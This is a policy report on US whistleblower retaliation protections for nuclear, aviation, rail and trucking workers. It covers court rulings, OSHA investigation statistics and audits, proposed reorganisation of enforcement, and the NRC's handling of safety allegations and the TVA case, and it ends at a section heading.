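A worker can prove every element of a retaliation claim and still lose to the employer's defense. BNSF Railway fired a conductor named Rookaird, who claimed that the railroad was punishing him for testing the air brakes on a train. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for his side in *Parker v. BNSF Railway Company* (2024), but the full court then took up the case and ruled for BNSF. *Full 9th Circ. Affirms BNSF Railway's Win In Retaliation Suit* (Ottaway, 2025) noted that Rookaird had died before the full court ruled.

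In *Parker v. BNSF Railway Co* (2025), the full Ninth Circuit agreed that the brake test had played a small role in the firing and that a small role is enough. It described the employer's burden as steep but found that BNSF had met it, so Rookaird's side got nothing. *BNSF secures unanimous en banc Ninth Circuit win in FRSA whistleblower lawsuit* (2025), by the railroad's lawyers at Jones Day, presents the ruling as a correction of the earlier panel, which they say had raised the burden on employers.

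In an earlier case, BNSF tried an easier defense. Michael Frost claimed that the railroad had fired him for filing an injury report, and BNSF argued that it had an "honest belief" that it was acting properly. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled that such a belief was not enough to avoid liability, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects “Honest Belief” Defense in Whistleblower Retaliation Case*. A manager can sincerely believe that a worker broke a rule and still act partly because of a report.

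An employer's best protection is therefore a record of the problem that predates the worker's report. Exclusive Jets had little such documentation. Criticism recorded only after a worker speaks up deserves much less weight, because a manager who wants to get rid of someone can start criticizing their work at any time.

### The Nicholas Air case

In 2019 Colin DeBuse, a captain in training at Nicholas Air, was observing a flight when the captain, the only person on board qualified to fly the aircraft, left the cockpit at high altitude. The captain also did not wear an oxygen mask when the rules required one. DeBuse reported him and refused to keep training with him on passenger flights. The company did not assign another instructor and told DeBuse in writing that it was putting him on unpaid leave "based on your refusal to fly with Capt. Lee", according to AVweb.

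After that letter, there was little doubt about causation, and the company did not contest it before the ARB. It argued instead that the refusal was not protected because AIR21 has no clause on refusing to work. The ARB held that DeBuse, by refusing, still gave the company information related to a violation, because he reasonably believed that flying with the captain would be reckless under FAA rules. It also rejected the argument that he lost protection once the company had dealt with his concerns. The ruling protects workers more than the nuclear rule, under which a worker may have to return to the job once the employer has adequately explained why it is safe.

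DeBuse won about $2,700 in back pay for the 15 days, plus interest and legal costs, but lost the more valuable part of his claim, which concerned his firing. Nicholas Air had offered him simulator training with an outside firm and fired him when he did not sign the training agreement. An administrative law judge found that his protected activity had contributed to the firing too, but that the company had proved it would have fired him anyway. DeBuse did not appeal.

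That finding is debatable. In *Murray* the Supreme Court said the right approach is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If DeBuse had never refused to fly with the captain, Nicholas Air would presumably have continued his training with that captain, and might never have asked him to sign the agreement. On that view, the company had a lawful reason to fire him only because he had refused. The company could reply that it had solved his safety problem and would have fired any trainee who turned down required training. DeBuse did not appeal, so neither the ARB nor a court had to decide between these arguments.

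The ARB vacated an ALJ's first award and sent the case back, then upheld the second award in December 2024. The Fifth Circuit rejected the company's challenge on September 10, 2026, about seven years after the flight. Few pilots would hire a lawyer to pursue such a small award for that long if a losing employer did not have to pay the pilot's legal fees.

### Getting the job back

Preliminary reinstatement is supposed to protect workers from this kind of delay, and most of the safety laws require it once OSHA finds merit in a complaint. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), a trucking case, because the driver's interest in a wage and the public's interest in safe trucks can outweigh the employer's interest in choosing its staff. But the Court required the government to first tell the employer what evidence it has and give the employer a chance to respond.

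An employer can refuse to obey a preliminary reinstatement order and wait to see whether anyone goes to court to enforce it. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a corporate fraud whistleblower case under AIR21's procedures and burdens of proof, the Second Circuit threw out an order enforcing preliminary reinstatement. Two of the three judges supported that result for different reasons, so the law remained unsettled.

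Nuclear workers must win before an administrative law judge to get preliminary reinstatement, but their orders look easier to enforce than those under AIR21, the aviation law. The nuclear law lets the Labor Department or the worker sue to enforce any order issued under the subsection that provides for preliminary relief, while AIR21's enforcement clauses refer only to final orders. Congress could fix this with a short amendment to AIR21.

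Even an enforceable reinstatement order may come too late, because the worker may already have found another job. Jones's award included back pay, damages, legal costs and a clean personnel file, but not his old job, because JetBlue had already hired him.

### Back pay and damages

Jones's back pay came to $196,005. The ALJ added $15,000 for emotional harm. No doctor or psychologist had testified, but the ARB upheld the $15,000 because Jones's own account was credible and the company did not rebut it. The ARB also decided that interest on back pay in aviation cases should compound daily instead of quarterly. At 7% interest, this change would add about $126 a year on back pay of this size.

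A worker also has to look for other work, and the Fourth Circuit sent Jones's case back on this point. Less than a month after Exclusive Jets fired him, Gama Aviation offered him a job as a captain. Gama withdrew the offer when he did not return a training agreement on time, despite his calls to the recruiter. He later worked for Walmart and a city government.

The ARB had held that losing a job offer stops back pay only if the worker was guilty of gross misconduct or deliberately broke company rules. The court said workers must use "reasonable diligence" to find and keep suitable work, but the employer must prove they didn't. Gama's offer came so early that Jones could lose much of his award because of one late form.

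The reasonable diligence rule is fair in most jobs but riskier for workers in a small industry. A worker with a reputation as a troublemaker may get only one job offer in two years, and a minor mistake in handling it can cost the worker more than the retaliation did.

### Settlements

Many claims end in a settlement, as John Barnett's did. A worker has good reason to accept one, given the delay and the risk that the employer will prove its defense. In nuclear cases, the statute bars the Labor Department from settling a claim without the worker's consent.

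Settlements usually don't establish whether the employer retaliated, and confidential terms can keep coworkers from learning what happened. Some employers have also sought to restrict testimony, as in Macktal's settlement with the nuclear construction company Brown & Root, which limited his freedom to testify about safety. The Secretary of Labor tried to strike only that term, but the Fifth Circuit held in 1991 that the Secretary had to accept or reject the whole agreement. The Secretary rejected it, which is partly why Macktal waited so long for a hearing. A better law would void such terms without canceling the payment.

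### Challenges to Labor Department judges

Employers have also begun to challenge the judges themselves, arguing among other things that the law makes administrative law judges too hard to fire. An agency can remove a judge only if a board finds good cause, and the board's members have had job protection of their own. Critics say this leaves the president too little control over officials who exercise executive power. The Fifth Circuit accepted that argument about the Securities and Exchange Commission's judges in 2022, and in February 2025 the Justice Department said it would stop defending the judges' protections.

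Nicholas Air was therefore in a favorable court, but it had raised its argument too late. It first did so 60 days after the ARB's decision, in a request to reconsider, and the ARB ruled that the company had forfeited the argument, according to the Department of Labor. The Fifth Circuit found no basis for overturning the result.

The other argument is that employers have a right to a jury. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the SEC could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own judges, because the Constitution entitles defendants to a jury trial. Butler Amusements, a carnival operator, relied on that case to challenge Labor Department penalties over seasonal work visas. According to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Dismisses Carnival Operator’s Agency Law Judge Appeal* (2026), a federal district judge ruled that the department's judges had authority to decide the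 dispute, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal in March 2026 because the company had not pursued it. BNSF had more success with the jury argument in the Eighth Circuit, in the rail case over a $220,000 award.

A win for employers on this point would hurt aviation workers most. AIR21 has no kick-out provision that would let them take their claims to federal court, so if the courts stopped administrative law judges from hearing those claims, airline and aircraft workers might have nowhere to bring them until Congress changed the law.

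## Investigating complaints at OSHA

Nearly every retaliation claim under these laws starts with an OSHA investigator. About 70% of the complaints OSHA receives fall under the OSH Act, and administrative law judges do not hear those cases. In fiscal year 2025, the agency received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352 of them, fewer than one in four, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

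### Screening and docketing

An OSHA investigator first checks whether a whistleblower law covers the complaint, whether it was filed on time and whether it alleges retaliation. If it passes, OSHA dockets it, which means recording it as a case and telling both sides in writing that the agency intends to investigate.

*COVID-19* (2020), an audit by the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, gives the most detailed account of OSHA's complaint screening. From February to May 2020, OSHA received 4,101 whistleblower complaints. It closed 2,220 of them after screening, in an average of 10 days, docketed 1,133, and referred 568 to states that run their own workplace safety programs. Another 180 were still waiting. OSHA can close a complaint at this stage because no whistleblower law covers it, or because a worker with a good OSH Act case filed a day after the 30-day deadline.

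The same investigators screen new complaints and investigate open ones. During the pandemic they told the auditors that they had put off investigations to keep up with screening. OSHA's New York region had just started a trial that let investigators close some OSH Act complaints by letter without first contacting the worker, and the March 2026 directive now allows this more widely. OSHA has also changed its online form to redirect people whose complaints belong with another agency. The number of docketed cases has held steady since then, which OSHA takes as evidence that the form turns away only complaints outside OSHA's jurisdiction.

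### The investigation

After both sides have put their case in writing, the investigator interviews managers and coworkers and reviews documents. OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) also covers "pretext testing", or checking whether the employer's stated reason for the punishment was the real one. The investigator then writes a report, which a supervisor must review. OSHA planned to make recorded interviews mandatory in fiscal year 2026 so that supervisors and lawyers could check what a witness said.

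Mediation can shorten an OSHA investigation. If both sides agree to it, an OSHA employee with no role in the investigation tries to help them settle. The investigation stops during the talks, so a worker without a salary loses time if they fail to reach a settlement.

The other procedure lets a worker ask OSHA to end its investigation early and issue findings, so that the case can go to an administrative law judge. OSHA's San Francisco region, Region IX, began testing this in August 2016 for 19 statutes, and the 2022 manual includes it. Airline and aircraft workers have the most to gain, because AIR21 does not let them move a delayed case to federal court. But a worker who uses the procedure probably gives up the chance of an early reinstatement order, and cases before the judges can also be slow, as John Barnett's case against Boeing shows.

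### How the claims end

OSHA publishes a yearly count of how its investigations end. The table adds up the figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Law | Decisions | Merit finding | Settled | Settled other | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Kick-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 159 | 2 | 4 | 39 | 91 | 17 | 6 |
| Aviation (AIR21) | 484 | 13 | 28 | 53 | 330 | 60 | 0 |
| Rail | 1,318 | 20 | 34 | 134 | 895 | 113 | 122 |
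| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 | 251 | 185 | 1,226 | 201 | 56 |
| Workplace safety (OSH Act) | 12,957 | 105 | 1,865 | 1,578 | 6,966 | 2,443 | 0 |
| All OSHA's whistleblower laws | 19,003 | 203 | 2,315 | 2,255 | 10,808 | 3,097 | 325 |

OSHA found merit in about 1% of cases overall, including only two nuclear cases in six years. Workers get something more often than that, because an employer that expects to lose has good reason to settle before OSHA issues its findings. When settlements are included, 28% of nuclear cases and 19% of aviation cases ended with what OSHA calls a "positive outcome" for the worker.

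OSHA's tables don't define "settled" and "settled other". Its manual distinguishes between settlements that use OSHA's own agreement and settlements that the employer and worker negotiate and submit for OSHA's approval. "Settled other" most likely means the second kind. If so, 39 of the 43 nuclear settlements were negotiated privately, compared with fewer than half of those under the OSH Act. Nuclear workers may settle privately more often because they can take their case to a judge without OSHA, so they have more use for a lawyer, who can also negotiate for them.

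The tables also don't show what the settlements were worth, so a settlement for two weeks' pay counts the same as one for two years' pay. OSHA's *Settling a Whistleblower Case* says a worker can't sign away the right to give information to a government agency or to testify, which would rule out a term like the one in Macktal's settlement with Brown & Root. But OSHA rejects a promise not to work for the employer again only if it finds the promise too restrictive, so a case with a "positive outcome" can still end with the worker who reported a plant's problems no longer working there.

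OSHA dismissed 57% of nuclear cases and 68% of aviation cases, but a dismissal doesn't prove that the claim was unfounded. The tables stop at OSHA's decision, so they count Michael Jones's complaint against Exclusive Jets as a dismissal, although he later won. Some dismissals also involve workers who stopped answering OSHA's messages, perhaps because they had a weak case, or because they had found another job and given up waiting.

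### The fall in nuclear complaints

OSHA docketed 53 nuclear complaints in fiscal year 2017 and 13 in fiscal year 2023. The table compares this drop with changes in other industries. Its 2017 figures come from OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*.

| Law | FY 2017 | FY 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 53 | 13 | −75% |
| Rail | 293 | 134 | −54% |
| Aviation (AIR21) | 106 | 64 | −40% |
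| Trucking | 424 | 361 | −15% |
| Food | 74 | 86 | +16% |
| Workplace safety (OSH Act) | 1,932 | 2,309 | +20% |
| All OSHA's whistleblower laws | 3,303 | 3,243 | −2% |

The most hopeful explanation is that nuclear employers punished fewer people. If so, they improved very quickly, since complaints fell to 31 in fiscal year 2018 alone. The pandemic can't explain the early part of the decline, because complaints had already fallen to 25 in the year ending September 2019. Some reactors closed during this period, but most kept running, so closures probably explain only a small part of the decline.

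Another explanation is that workers stopped believing a complaint was worth the trouble. OSHA warns in its budget request that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards, because they fear that OSHA will take too long to investigate if their employer retaliates. Nuclear workers have more reason than most to avoid a slow process, since an employer's objection suspends OSHA's reinstatement order.

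Workers may also have gone to state courts, which hear some retaliation claims, or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose own process for safety concerns may be enough for someone who mainly wants the hazard fixed. The tables count only docketed complaints, so the number would also fall if OSHA rejected more nuclear complaints at screening.

The counts fit all of these explanations. The large drops in rail and aviation complaints suggest that at least part of the cause lay outside the nuclear industry, perhaps in how OSHA handled complaints under its specialized laws. OSHA's tables would show zero complaints both for a plant where workers are afraid to file and for one where they have no reason to. Separating fear from good management would require asking nuclear workers whether they had been punished and, if so, why they had not filed.

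### What the auditors found

In 2018 a former investigator in OSHA's San Francisco region blew the whistle on the agency's whistleblower program, claiming that its handling of complaints had broken down and that it was failing to protect workers. The Office of Special Counsel referred the claims to the Secretary of Labor, who asked the Inspector General to look into them. The Inspector General then published *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020).

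The auditors found that OSHA often skipped basic work, though they found no misconduct or gross mismanagement. They checked 75 investigations against eight essential steps from OSHA's manual, and in 72 of them (96%) at least one step was missing or faulty.

| Essential step | Cases with an error, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's review | 54 |
| Identifying and contacting witnesses | 40 |
| Contact with the worker | 37 |
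| Addressing the basic elements of retaliation | 20 |
| Contact with the employer | 16 |
| Coordination with other agencies | 16 |
| Telling both sides about appeal rights | 2 |
| Telling both sides about the decision | 0 |

The 96% figure overstates how poor the work was, because one lapse was enough to count a case as incomplete. For example, investigators failed to get details of the worker's allegation in only 2 of the 37 cases with errors in contacting the worker. The witness errors matter more, because a coworker who heard a manager complain about a report may be the only person who can prove why the worker was fired.

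OSHA agreed with the auditors on 59% of the errors. For another 26%, it argued that the missed step was unnecessary because the case had ended in a settlement, a withdrawal or a dismissal for lack of cooperation. The auditors replied that OSHA had enough time to call a witness in those cases, which had been open for an average of 613 days.

Sixty-six of the 75 investigations, or 88%, exceeded the statutory limit of 30, 60 or 90 days, by an average of 634 days. The former investigator had chosen 15 of the cases, and these were slower than the rest, but 52 of the other 60 were also late, by about 580 days on average. Few people can go that long without a salary while waiting for a first decision.

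A staff shortage explains part of the delay. In fiscal year 2015 the region went from six investigators to three, and the average caseload reached 87. The former investigator was one of those who left. Investigators interviewed for the Inspector General's pandemic audit thought a caseload of no more than 20 open cases was best, but reported caseloads of 19 to 45 in 2020, depending on the region.

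The Inspector General has audited the program several times, with very different results.

| Audit | Cases examined | Missing at least one essential step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | 172, from four regions and three statutes | 80% | 150 days on average to close a case |
| September 2015 | 132, from three regions | 18% | 72% late, by 163 days on average; 238 days to close |
| August 2020 | National data | Not measured | 279 days to close |
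| November 2020 | 75, all but one from the San Francisco region | 96% | 88% late, by 634 days on average |

The auditors warned that the 18% and 96% results are not statistically comparable because they came from different regions and periods, so the rise doesn't show that the whole program collapsed in five years. The 2015 audit covered 17 months of cases and the November 2020 audit covered eight years. In one 17-month period within those eight years, 76% of the sampled cases were late, by an average of 221 days, which is much closer to the 2015 result. The average time to close a case nearly doubled from 2010 to 2020, which is better evidence of a national decline.

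OSHA maintains that the time limits are not binding, and courts, including the Fifth Circuit in *Roadway Express v. Dole* (1991), have agreed that it can finish an investigation after the deadline. This keeps workers from losing their claims because of the agency's delay, but it also means that OSHA faces no consequences for missing a deadline. In 2015 the auditors recommended that OSHA find a way to balance speed and quality within the time limits, and by July 2020 it still had not done so to their satisfaction.

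The auditors could not say whether the missing steps changed any outcomes, because nobody knows what a witness would have said if the investigator had called. They also found no sign that OSHA favored employers, but they checked only the tone of its letters and whether it had granted reasonable extensions. Those checks would reveal open bias, but not a case that an employer won because the investigator accepted its account and spoke to no one else.

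### Staff and backlog in 2025

In fiscal year 2025, OSHA set up two "Tiger Teams" to work through its oldest cases, and the average age of a pending investigation fell to 151 days. The budget request gives the previous year's figure as 184 days in one place and 187 in another.

The request contains a bigger contradiction about staff. One table lists 141 full-time staff for the whistleblower program in fiscal year 2025, and another lists 114. The second figure fits a steady decline from 145 in 2023 to 130 in 2024, and Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, also uses it in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. If 114 is right, OSHA reduced its backlog after losing about a fifth of its whistleblower staff in two years. If 141 is right, the program grew in 2025, which may explain the improvement.

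The 151 days is the average age of cases still pending, so it can't be compared with the 279 days from 2020, which measured how long closed cases had taken from start to finish. Closing many old cases lowers the average age of those that remain, even though the workers in the old cases waited just as long. The average pending case was already past the longest statutory limit, 90 days. OSHA docketed 107 more cases than it completed that year, so the number of open cases probably grew.

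OSHA does not plan to keep up this pace. It expected to complete 2,574 cases in fiscal year 2026, about a fifth fewer than the 3,245 it completed in 2025. Its targets for the average age of pending cases are 260 days in 2026 and 185 days in 2027, both longer than the average it has already achieved. These targets may be cautious, but they give managers little reason to complete cases faster.

OSHA made more progress on its national office's reviews of dismissed OSH Act claims, where the average wait for pending reviews fell from 332 days to 85. The longer wait was especially hard on workers with these claims because the review is their main chance to get a dismissal reversed.

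### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

The Trump administration's budget for fiscal year 2027 would have OSHA investigate whistleblower complaints only under the OSH Act. A new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department would take over the other 24 whistleblower laws, including those for nuclear plants, aviation, railroads, trucking and pipelines. The office would also enforce some rules against discrimination by federal contractors and handle discrimination complaints from the department's own employees. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $35.4 million and 110 staff for the office.

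OSHA argues that the other laws have slowed its work on OSH Act cases and that the change would let it concentrate on "safety and health-related" investigations. That description is odd because reports about reactors and aircraft also concern safety, and the plan would move them to a civil rights office. But investigators might get better at their cases by specializing, since most of the 24 laws share procedures and burdens of proof that differ from the OSH Act's.

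OSHA would lose 38 of its 114 whistleblower staff, or a third, along with about 30% of its complaints. Although these shares are similar, dividing an already small team is risky. A nuclear or pipeline worker's case would depend on a few dozen people who had just changed offices. Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, predicted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that the transferred cases would "rot". He argued that the government should instead give OSHA more money for its backlog.

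The plan also doesn't explain what would happen to a complaint that falls under more than one law. The air ambulance crew who complained about mold, for example, had claims under both AIR21 and the OSH Act. At present one OSHA investigator can look into both. After a transfer, two offices might interview the same witnesses and reach different conclusions about the same firing, unless the department lets one take the lead. Hema Steele, a lawyer at Conn Maciel Carey, told Bloomberg Law that she hoped the department would settle such questions before it made the change.

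So far, Congress has moved roughly in the administration's direction on OSHA funding. On June 9, 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved $576.9 million for the agency, slightly less than the administration had requested, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*. The committee split along party lines, and its bill would also abolish the office that now enforces the rules for federal contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Republicans Advance Budget Cuts for Labor Department* (2026). The Senate committee had not published its bill by then.

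The transfer may not need Congress's approval, though. Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the 24 laws give their powers to the Secretary of Labor, who can assign them to another office. Congress's main influence would be over the new office's budget. The department does not appear to have announced the transfer by October 1, 2026, when fiscal year 2027 began. Until it does, nuclear and aviation workers still file their complaints with OSHA, under the same deadlines.

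## Handling safety concerns at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A nuclear worker who mainly wants a fault fixed can go directly to the NRC instead of OSHA. The NRC's allegation program investigates safety concerns whether or not anyone has suffered retaliation. The NRC also has its own rule against retaliation, which it can enforce without waiting for the Labor Department. But the NRC cannot restore a worker's job or lost pay, and contacting it does not pause the deadline for filing a claim with OSHA.

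### From a concern to a closing letter

Suppose a technician at a reactor believes that her crew signed for a pump test it never ran. She can tell a resident inspector, one of the NRC staff stationed at each operating plant, or call the agency's hotline. The NRC calls her report an "allegation", meaning a claim of impropriety or inadequacy that nobody has confirmed. One allegation often contains several concerns. Hers contains at least two, that the pump may not work and that someone may have falsified a record.

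NRC staff do not tell a plant who raised a safety concern unless they have a strong reason, such as an urgent danger they cannot deal with otherwise. The protection is weaker if the worker also complains of retaliation, since investigators can hardly ask the company about a demotion, for example, without naming her. In a small workplace, the details of a concern may be enough to identify the person who raised it, so the NRC does not publish allegation counts for most of the smaller companies and hospitals that use nuclear materials.

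A panel of NRC managers and specialists called the Allegation Review Board, which is separate from the Labor Department's ARB, usually meets within a month to decide how serious each concern is and who should look into it. It might send an inspector to check the pump and ask the NRC's Office of Investigations to look into the false record. It can also refer a concern to the plant's owner and ask for a written response, which NRC staff then assess.

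Referring a concern to the plant's owner saves inspectors' time, and the owner knows the plant best and has to make any repair. But it means the company investigates itself, so the board generally avoids referral when the concern is about the managers who would answer it, or when the details would reveal who complained.

When it finishes its review, the NRC writes to the technician to explain what it found. If the concern is about a company licensed by an Agreement State, the NRC passes it to the state and withholds the worker's name if the worker asks.

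The NRC received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. It substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024, down from 26% the year before. Over five years, it substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns at reactors and 47% at companies that use nuclear materials. An unsubstantiated concern may still be true. For example, the NRC could not evaluate one anonymous report from the Quad Cities plant in Illinois because it was too vague.

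### Separating the hazard from the firing

If a technician is fired after reporting a possibly faulty pump, an agency has some reason to put off investigating the pump until the Labor Department rules on the firing. Waiting avoids interviewing the same witnesses twice and reaching conclusions that the employer's lawyers could use in the Labor Department case, but it could leave a faulty pump unrepaired.

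Subsection (j) of section 211, which Congress added in 1992 and which appears in the U.S. Code under *Employee protection*, forbids the NRC and the Department of Energy to delay appropriate action on an alleged "substantial safety hazard" because of a retaliation complaint or the investigation of one. The agencies also may not consider a Labor Department finding of no retaliation when they decide whether a hazard exists. For example, OSHA might dismiss a technician's complaint because she filed it on day 181, one day after the deadline, but that has no bearing on whether the pump she reported is safe.

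The second rule works in only one direction. If the Labor Department finds that the company did retaliate, the NRC can take that into account. This makes sense because a company that punishes someone for a warning may have something to hide.

Subsection (j) applies only to substantial hazards and sets no deadline, so the NRC can respond slowly for lack of inspectors without violating it. A mandamus action would be little help, because the word "appropriate" gives the NRC a great deal of discretion. Still, AIR21 has no equivalent, and Congress could easily copy the clause.

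### Penalizing the employer

The NRC's employee protection rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.7, covers the same retaliation as section 211, and the NRC calls this retaliation "discrimination". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows the agency to deny, suspend or revoke a license, or to fine the license holder, an applicant or their contractors. The NRC (2007) adopted the rule that allows it to fine contractors. A separate rule on deliberate misconduct, listed in the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, lets the agency act against individual managers and ban them from nuclear work.

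A parallel rule for new reactors, in the eCFR's *Employee protection*, covers companies that hold or have applied for approval of a standard reactor design. Section 211 does not name these companies. A reactor designer that has not yet applied for anything may still fall outside the rule.

A worker who complains of retaliation must first give facts that support a reasonable inference that it occurred. In 2024, 41% of reactor complaints met that test. The NRC offers workers who meet it a choice between an investigation and mediation with the employer. Mediation is voluntary, and either side can leave at any time.

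The NRC offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and the worker and employer accepted in eight cases. By mid-April 2025, one of the cases mediated in 2024 had settled and two were still open. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled. Although nuclear complaints to OSHA have fallen sharply, the 18 offers suggest nuclear workers are still reporting retaliation, and some may prefer to report it to the NRC.

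If the employee and the company settle, the NRC stops pursuing the retaliation claim and does not penalize the company. Mediation can repair a working relationship faster than an investigation, which can take up to a year, but it also lets a company pay to avoid a public finding.

By April 30, 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of those that had closed, five in six ended because the worker withdrew. The NRC substantiates roughly one in five reactor concerns overall, so technical faults seem much easier for it to confirm than retaliatory motives.

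### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The NRC has tried nearly all of these tools on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs three nuclear plants in Tennessee and Alabama.

A confirmatory order is a list of corrective actions that a company agrees to and the NRC then makes binding. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) received one in 2009. According to the NRC (2017), TVA's Watts Bar plant violated that order from November 2014 to August 2016 by failing to properly carry out a process for checking that firings and other discipline were not retaliation. *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order* reports that the agency responded with another confirmatory order, which it and TVA negotiated in mediation. A company has little to fear from violating an order if the result is another negotiated order.

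The next case began in March 2018, when Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, complained that several colleagues were harassing and undermining her. They included Beth Wetzel, who worked under her, and Michael McBrearty, who worked at the Sequoyah plant. A TVA lawyer investigated and upheld the complaint against McBrearty. TVA put him on paid leave for 83 days, until he resigned for another job. Wetzel, meanwhile, told vice president Joseph Shea that Henderson used TVA's internal processes to punish people. TVA's lawyers called Wetzel's conduct harassment and recommended firing her. An internal review board set up to catch retaliation approved the recommendation, and TVA fired her in January 2019.

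NRC staff concluded that TVA had used the harassment complaint as a pretext to punish two people for raising safety concerns. In August 2020 the NRC (2020) announced a $606,942 fine for TVA, a five-year ban on Shea and a violation notice for Henderson. The ban took effect immediately, before any hearing. The fine equaled about half an hour of TVA's revenue, which exceeded $10 billion a year. The ban was a much heavier penalty because it could have ended Shea's career.

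All three actions failed. A licensing board, a panel of judges within the NRC, ruled that the staff had no evidence that TVA's lawyers and review board had acted as cover for Shea. The NRC's five-member governing Commission unanimously upheld the ruling, and in January 2021 the staff withdrew the ban and the notice to Henderson. The staff's evidence against Shea may have been poor, but managers at any company where lawyers and a review board approve each firing could use the same defense. A process meant to prevent retaliation can therefore also make deliberate retaliation harder to prove.

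TVA then challenged the fine before another panel, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which threw out three of the four violations and part of the last (*Memorandum and Order*, 2021). The judges held that the rule covers only actions that change a worker's "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". A colleague's complaint, the investigation it prompts and paid leave do not normally do that, they found. The staff had argued for a wider test of whether the action would deter a reasonable worker from raising concerns.

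The judges had the better reading of the statute. They were also right that an employer cannot know without investigating whether a harassment complaint is really about someone's safety reports. But nearly three months of enforced leave, even on full pay, would discourage most people from raising a concern, as would seeing it happen to a colleague. Congress could cover such treatment by adding threats and harassment to section 211, as it did in the False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government. Other licensing boards do not have to follow the decision, but any nuclear employer can cite it.

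Only Wetzel's firing remained for a hearing. The judges called the evidence of retaliation "scant" so far, but they thought witnesses should testify. Five days later, before the hearing could take place, the NRC staff withdrew the whole case with the *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021), and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) closed it. As in John Barnett's case against Boeing, nobody decided whether the employer had retaliated.

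TVA workers could still turn to the Labor Department. EHS Today's *Tennessee Valley Authority Must Reinstate Former Employee* describes an OSHA order to reinstate a worker whom TVA had put on leave and then fired. The worker had raised nuclear safety concerns and taken part in an internal TVA investigation of a chilled workplace.

### Chilling effect letters

The NRC can act when workers are afraid to raise safety concerns, even without proving retaliation. In 1996, while dealing with the Millstone plant in Connecticut, it issued a policy statement calling for a "safety conscious work environment", in which workers are not afraid to speak up. When the NRC concludes that workers are afraid and that the company needs to fix this, it typically sends a "chilling effect letter" to make sure the company is doing so. Such a letter could address paid leave and internal investigations, which the judges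 in the TVA case held that the rule does not cover.

The NRC uses allegation counts to help decide which plants to examine. Workers who trust their managers will often tell them first, so a surge of reports to the NRC from inside one plant may mean that workers there have lost that trust. In 2024 the median operating site had three allegations from its own workers or anonymous sources. The NRC takes a closer look at a two-reactor site when its count exceeds three times the median. That year the St. Lucie plant in Florida had 20 and Quad Cities had 11.

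At St. Lucie, a specialist in safety culture led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. The team found that senior managers' behavior had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up their chain of command. During a routine inspection the same year, inspectors had interviewed 12 people from other departments, who felt free to speak up, although most were hesitant to use the company's concerns program. The NRC would have missed the problem in operations if it had relied on those 12 interviews.

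The NRC nevertheless sent no chilling effect letters in 2024, to St. Lucie or anyone else. It followed up with inspections and reviewed the company's corrective actions, and an inspection in March 2025 found no new problems. This may have been enough to fix the workplace, but a public letter would also have shown the operators that the NRC had believed them.

The next table shows allegations from all sources outside the NRC at four sites, from the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*.

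| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Vogtle, new reactors | 29 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The fall at St. Lucie may have happened because managers improved. It could also have happened because workers had given up on the NRC, though the follow-up interviews make that less likely. At Quad Cities, the NRC spoke to 179 people in late 2024 and judged the environment adequate, so the surge there may have had less to do with fear.

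### Disagreement among the NRC's own staff

The NRC can also be wrong, as it was about the Davis-Besse reactor in 2001, and its own engineers may be the first to notice. Sovereign immunity keeps them from using section 211, so they depend largely on the agency's internal procedures for dissent, called the Differing Views Program.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two routes for employees to raise safety concerns, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). They can object to a position through the "nonconcurrence" process while staff are still reviewing it, or file a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has adopted it. Traditionally, a panel of colleagues has examined the opinion and a senior manager has ruled on it, and the employee could then appeal to a higher official.

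The NRC revised the program on March 6, 2026, to resolve disputes faster. Nuclear News attributed the change to the 2024 ADVANCE Act and to Executive Order 14300, President Trump's May 2025 order to overhaul the agency. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that open debate leads to better and more defensible decisions.

Faster reviews could help dissenters, because an opinion that takes a year to resolve may come too late to affect a license. But a review can also get shorter because fewer people examine the question. Dissatisfaction with the program predates the revision. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) describes a June 2025 workshop of former commissioners, senior leaders and staff that included a session on improving differing professional opinions.

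### Changes since May 2025

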